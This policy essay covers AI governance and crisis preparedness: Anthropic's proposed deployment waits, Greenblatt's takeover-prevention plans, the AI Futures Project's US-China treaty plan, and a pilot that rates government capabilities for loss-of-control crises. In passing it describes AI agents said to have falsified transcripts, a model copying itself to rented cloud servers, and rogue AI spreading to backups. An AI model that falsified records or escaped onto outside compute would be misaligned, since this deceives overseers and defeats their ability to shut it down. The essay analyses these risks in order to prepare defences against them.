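Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This is much less than a complete pause, since the company can continue its research with older models, but the wait will apply again to each model that advances the frontier.

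In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development to estimate the combined effect. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because the AI models already in use were only slightly worse than the new ones. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the danger.

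These estimates also show roughly how much of its lead a company would lose by waiting alone. A 60-day rule could use up about four months, twice the low end of Greenblatt's range. The 14-day rule would use up a little over a month, so even a company with a two-month lead could stay ahead. Anthropic has therefore chosen a promise it can probably keep. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop.

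Anthropic also announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, but reports differ on what it is delaying. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) and the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describe a delay to its training. Anthropic may have delayed both, since Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that the company had held back releases until it could improve its filters against misuse. Amodei said the delay could be extended if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January.

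Anthropic did delay a model nine months after giving up its promise to do so, showing that a company can pause without a pledge. Investors did not seem worried, as the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. But because the company chose the delay and could end it at any time, its rivals have little assurance about what it will do next time.

### Different plans for different amounts of cooperation

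Planners who cannot command the other parties can make plans for different levels of help from them. Greenblatt sets out five plans for preventing AI systems from taking over, each assuming less political support than the one before.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
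| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of its computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none, so the priority is to build political support |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but the plans usefully distinguish what would be best from what a particular group can do. Greenblatt thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the people who work at AI companies especially important. Under Plan D, which would not need a promise from any rival, a small team would use its limited computing power to get useful safety research out of AI systems and prepare to hand more of the work over to them.

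When a company publishes a fallback plan for a world without cooperation, it tells rivals that it will keep racing if they do, which weakens any threat or promise to stop. Governments negotiating a treaty face the same problem and usually keep their fallback positions private. AI companies could publish what they would do if others cooperated and keep some of their other plans confidential. But outsiders would then have less to check, and they have had more reason to check since February 2026.

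### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a far more detailed plan for the most cooperative case, also called Plan A. In it the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. The plan has four principles:

- Buy time by banning sudden bursts of progress driven by automated AI research.
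- Publish how companies train frontier models.
- Let companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability.
- Make progress reversible, so that neither country gains by breaking the deal.

The two governments would not have to trust each other, according to Astral Codex Ten. They would control the supply of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that inspectors from both countries could monitor. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

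80,000 Hours reports that the authors give this plan, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. The plan also assumes an unusually wise American government, although other countries act in their own interests and try to cheat when it benefits them.

Another objection is that such agreements often collapse. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the AI deal might not last either, so the plan aims to finish the essential work within a decade or two. The hidden chips set a similar time limit, since the authors calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Better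 chips and methods could eventually make dangerous AI possible on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

The principle of reversibility also relies on a promise that would be hard to keep. If the deal failed, the two sides would destroy the computing power built since it began, so that neither could race ahead with it. But by then AI would be doing most of the work in both economies, and in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. A president who had promised to destroy the machines that supported everyone else would have strong reasons to break that promise. The proposed solution is to give the decision to the rival. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could destroy the buildings without attacking the owner's territory. This makes the threat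 more believable, but it also means either side could cripple the other's economy by mistake.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would require less agreement at the start. Engineers can also develop the monitoring equipment before anyone signs a treaty. According to Astral Codex Ten, this should take one or two years, so a government that waited for a crisis before ordering the equipment might get it too late.

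## A defence method made for unknown enemies: capability-based planning for AI

A government might want many things in an AI crisis besides equipment for monitoring data centres. It cannot afford all of them, and it does not know which crisis is coming. American defence planners had the same problem after the Cold War, and many of them turned to capability-based planning, which means deciding what one must be able to do across many possible crises rather than planning for a single scenario or enemy. This method depends less on knowing the enemy than any other that AI planners could borrow from the military.

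### Planning without a named enemy

For nearly four decades, starting under Robert McNamara in the 1960s, the Pentagon decided what forces it needed by imagining one or two very demanding wars. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), the RAND analyst Paul Davis called this a trick that had worked only because the Soviet threat was so large and varied that forces able to fight it could handle most other enemies. After the Soviet collapse, the Pentagon planned for wars against Iraq and North Korea instead, and its plans assumed larger threats from both than seemed likely.

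Even a harsh scenario makes some things easy for the defenders. An enormous army takes time to assemble, so a scenario that includes one also gives them plenty of warning. Forces that succeed in that scenario might still fail against a smaller army that attacks by surprise.

Davis proposes that planners begin with a long list of possible conflicts. For each one, they vary everything that could change the result: the politics, each side's strategy, the size of the forces, how well they fight, the terrain and weather, and any remaining assumptions. They then work out in which of these circumstances a given set of forces would succeed.

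One of Davis's examples is stopping an invading army within 100 kilometres by attacking it from a distance, mainly from the air. At 70 kilometres a day, the army would cover that distance in less than a day and a half. The defenders succeeded only when several conditions were met together. For instance, they could stop the army in time if they overcame the enemy's air defences within a day, slowed the army to 35 kilometres a day, and started with the equivalent of 100 fighter aircraft, each destroying at least four armoured vehicles a day. Success also required the invaders to give up after losing 1,000 vehicles.

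Davis's definition of the method also includes a budget. Without one, planners could justify buying almost anything, because they could imagine a crisis that required it.

The method was in use before it had a name. In 1979 Davis was the lead author of a Pentagon study of the Persian Gulf, where the United States had almost no forces. The study led to ships loaded with equipment for the Marines, and to a rapid deployment force that later became US Central Command. Its main scenario was an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, planners switched to defending Iran, but the new forces were still useful when Iraq did invade Kuwait in 1990. This is a good example of capabilities remaining useful after a plan changes, though Davis was describing his own work, and the original scenario turned out to be right.

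### What defence analysts disliked

The Pentagon officially adopted the approach in 2001, and critics soon complained that it let planners avoid studying real enemies. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) called it "intellectually lazy and simple to execute". The most consequential criticism came from advocates of ground forces during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?*

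Other critics said the method had replaced strategy, or that it helped officials justify expensive weapons. CSIS's *Bad Idea*, which collects these complaints, argues that the dispute is largely false. Davis had already written that planners need specific threats to think concretely. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) agreed that the main fault in earlier planning was its reliance on single scenarios, not its use of threats.

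AI planners should still take the criticism seriously, because they have real systems to study. A general list of functions might include "investigate the incident", but only someone who had studied the OpenAI agents of July 2026 would know to check whether the agents had falsified the transcripts.

Pentagon officials also used the word "capability" for three different things: an objective, such as taking a hill, the tasks involved, and the infantry company that carried them out. An AI plan could have the same problem. "The capability to shut down a data centre" might mean a legal power, a physical switch or a team that has practised the shutdown, and a government with one of these may believe it has all three.

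### Twelve terrorist attacks and no floods

The US Department of Homeland Security adapted Davis's method to civil emergencies after a presidential directive in December 2003. According to GAO's *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005), officials started with 15 scenarios and listed more than 1,600 tasks the scenarios would require. They chose about 300 critical tasks, then grouped these into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue or giving medicine to a whole population.

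Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The White House council that chose them left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it thought responders already knew how to handle them. Some state and local officials questioned the number and plausibility of the attack scenarios. The department replied that it meant the scenarios to cover the full range of things responders might have to do, and had never meant to rank them by risk.

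Mengesha and colleagues cite this list to warn that a biased set of scenarios produces a biased set of capabilities. However, the bias affected the capabilities less than one might expect. GAO found that 30 of the 36 applied to natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorism. Most of the difference was in prevention, since an earthquake, unlike a bombing, cannot be prevented. The emphasis on terrorism had a clearer effect on spending. The department had given state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, primarily to prepare for attacks, and local responders looked for equipment that they could also use in ordinary emergencies.

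Hurricane Katrina struck the month after GAO's report, and the government responded badly even though a major hurricane was on the list. The programme was still new, and the department did not expect to fully implement it until October 2008. Still, the example shows that including a scenario is only the first step in preparing for it.

In 2006 Congress allowed officials to develop scenarios that reflected the "relative risk" of all hazards, according to the U.S. Code. This brought back a judgement about likelihood that the department had deliberately avoided. The capabilities changed less. The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches each of the 37 capabilities on the 2007 list to one on the list that replaced it, though a few matches are awkward.

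There are now 32 core capabilities. FEMA's *Core Capability Development Sheets* (2020) gives communities a standard sentence for each one, with blanks for the numbers and the time limit. Once a town fills in the blanks, it can test the resulting claim in an exercise.

### Choosing AI scenarios

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues, a small team from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tried the method on AI. They chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible; the use of AI to concentrate power; AI-enabled biological threats; and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

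They described each class along three axes, each with two settings, to avoid just picking the scenarios that came to mind. For loss of control, the axes were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible or intangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself. The team then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

This makes some of the bias visible but does not remove it. Another team could have chosen different axes, such as whether the crisis took hours or months. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team usually took the more severe, so its crises may look harder to handle than typical ones. The team also compared its library with five possible worlds for 2030 described by the British government. Every scenario fitted at least two of them, but only 14% fitted the world called "Slow Burn".

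### Rating what a government must be able to do

The team defined a capability as a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "compute", meaning the ability to cut an AI system off from computing power. It listed 65 of these pairs. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates, and give two scores on three-point scales:

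- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?
- Effectiveness: how much would it help, from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis?
- Externalities: how much harm would using it do, from costing only money and effort to causing damage that lasts for years?

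Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government that cut off those computers within the first hour might end the crisis with little disruption, but it may not know by then that anything has happened. Raters therefore rate how well a capability would work from the earliest moment when the government would need it, know to use it, and be able to reach the target. To decide whether the government could improvise the capability, they look at the last moment before delay would make it less effective or more harmful.

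The team counts the scenarios in which a capability passes every condition of a decision rule. It does not add the ratings into one total, because a large benefit could then hide a severe harm. A government can choose the rule that suits its aims.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it is applicable, helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
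| Do no harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | it helps at least partly and has no substitute, and the scenario threatens humanity's survival |

Most rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. If this holds up, officials could start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the rankings are similar partly because four of the five rules require only that a capability help at least partly. Under the stricter "decisive only" rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system's deployment counted in 32%, the highest share.

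### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Across all the scenarios, it judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance because it could not improvise them in time. The problem was worst in the scenarios involving loss of control and concentration of power. In biological and cyber crises, existing institutions could do more of the work.

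In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once, so a government with 11 of them could still fail. Biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities, and one scenario, about winning a race to build AGI, had none. The team suggests that its list may have missed something for that scenario, or that an emergency response cannot solve the problem.

Mengesha and colleagues ask readers not to rely on these numbers, calling their set of ratings "arguably underpowered and limited". They assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two for each judgement, and had to guess about measures that no government has tried. A full exercise with 28 scenarios would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations to assess, requiring up to 9,100 answers from each rater. The method also assumes a generally competent government, does not include a check of what any real government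 has, and gives no guidance on when to act.

The finding that 12 out of 13 capabilities are necessary deserves particular caution. If the other 52 followed the same pattern, a government would need about 60 capabilities at once, and success would be close to impossible. The team may have started with unusually important capabilities, or its definition of "necessary" may be too broad. It counts a capability as necessary if the response would fail without it or without other measures that depend on it. Detecting a rogue system, identifying it and cutting off its computing power can therefore all count as necessary, even if they are closer to three steps of one job than to three separate jobs.

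### When everything has to work

Suppose a response requires 12 capabilities, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready. The chance that all 12 are ready is 0.9^12, or about 28%. Officials could truthfully report average readiness of 90% even if there was about a 72% chance that at least one required capability was not ready.

| Chance that each is ready | All 4 ready, if 4 are needed | All 12 ready, if 12 are needed |
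|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% |

Making one of the 12 capabilities certain, while leaving the others at 90%, would raise a government's chance of having all 12 ready only from 28% to 31%. Giving every capability an independent backup, also with a 90% chance of being ready, would raise it to 89%, because each capability would be missing only if both versions failed, a 1% chance. A simpler response that needed only four capabilities would have a 66% chance of having them all ready without any backups.

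Real capabilities are unlikely to be independent. If one well-run agency prepares all 12, or one law grants the powers they all need, they will tend to be ready together. At the extreme, either all 12 are ready or none are, and the chance of having the full set is 90%. But if they share a few engineers, using one may leave another without staff. Each could then be ready 90% of the time without all 12 ever being ready at once. Davis describes a similar problem in the US Army, where sending out one brigade could virtually incapacitate its division because the brigade needed so many of the division's support units.

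The figures are even less reliable against an opponent, because a hostile state or a rogue AI system can look for the weakest of the 12, which may have worked perfectly in every exercise. Planners can learn more by testing the whole response than by certifying each part, since a joint exercise would show whether three teams were counting on the same engineer.

The arithmetic also treats readiness as all or nothing. Mengesha and colleagues similarly write that a government with part of the set "may effectively hold nothing". This is probably too strong for many crises. Cutting off half of a rogue system's computers might slow it enough for officials to find the rest, although it could also alert the system and give it time to move.

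### Making society harder to break

A government could instead spend much of the money on general resilience, the ability of companies, public services and households to withstand damage and recover from it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), makes this case. It starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". In a complicated system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly connected, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Companies are now adding fast and sometimes unpredictable AI agents to such systems, so Jackson thinks planners should expect AI accidents even if everyone tries to prevent them.

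Jackson argues that resilience is also a way to compete, because the winner of an AI race will be whoever keeps the most benefit after subtracting the losses from accidents. A country that develops AI later but limits the damage could overtake the country that developed it first. This gives companies a selfish reason to prepare, which is useful because a government cannot order all of them to do so. But a company does not bear all the harm its AI does to others, so left to itself it will probably prepare too little.

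Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also favour this approach. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Society may have years to adapt if they are right, but if Cotra's twelve-month critical period is right, hospitals and power companies would have to finish most of the work before it began.

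Resilience avoids much of the fragility of a 12-part response because partial success still helps. If 60 out of 100 hospitals can work for a week without their computer networks, patients in those 60 are better off whatever the other 40 have done. Nobody has to identify the attacker first, and the same preparations help in a storm or an ordinary power cut.

The weakness of resilience is that recovery requires the damage to stop. Backup systems can carry a hospital through a short attack, but a rogue AI that keeps spreading could attack the backups too. The case for resilience is strongest in the futures Jackson concentrates on, which lie between great abundance and catastrophe. In the pilot, only the scenarios that threatened humanity's survival called for the ability to contain computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. If a fuller study confirms this result, a government worried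 about the worst cases would need all four kinds of containment as well as resilience.

### What to prepare first, and who would own it

The capabilities that ranked highest under most of the decision rules were forms of coordination. As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which working relationships a government already has with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a description of its research on advanced AI, includes the similar question of which "no regret" investments would be useful whether or not a new risk appears.

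Coordination is a sensible place to start, but it is useful only if there are capabilities to coordinate. Even an excellent committee that could meet within an hour would be of little use if nobody could cut off the computers.

One form of containment has already been tested in practice. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Officials can therefore quickly stop a model's deployment when one company controls access and obeys. But the shutdown also cut off American customers, whom the order did not target, and such a measure would not stop people from using stolen copies or models they had already downloaded.

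Deciding who should own these capabilities is harder than listing them. The US Secretary of Defense can set the Pentagon's requirements and choose which programmes to fund. But many of the capabilities needed in an AI crisis belong to private companies, and others would be spread across government departments. Britain's Cabinet Office led the 2026 assessment of national capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what AI crises would require from all departments together.

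CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends that the United States build general capacities to notice new risks, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would become the lead agency for AI risks, with enough money for the job. The White House's science office and the National Security Council would run a separate working group on AI and national security to prepare contingency plans. Regular exercises would bring together officials, companies and non-profits.

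The center has the technical knowledge to lead, but it is part of the Commerce Department and cannot give orders to the military or the health department. Under the CNAS proposal, three bodies could each have a claim to be in charge during a crisis. The president would need to decide in advance which of them has the final say, and which department must keep each capability ready. Assigning responsibility is most urgent for loss of control, because no existing agency is an obvious choice to handle it, whereas cyber and biological crises fall fairly clearly to existing agencies.

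Guarding against concentration of power requires a different arrangement. The rating method assumes a government acting in good faith, but the people using AI to seize power might be in the government. An agency that reported to them could not be relied on to stop them, so the courts and the legislature would need their own technical staff and sources of information.
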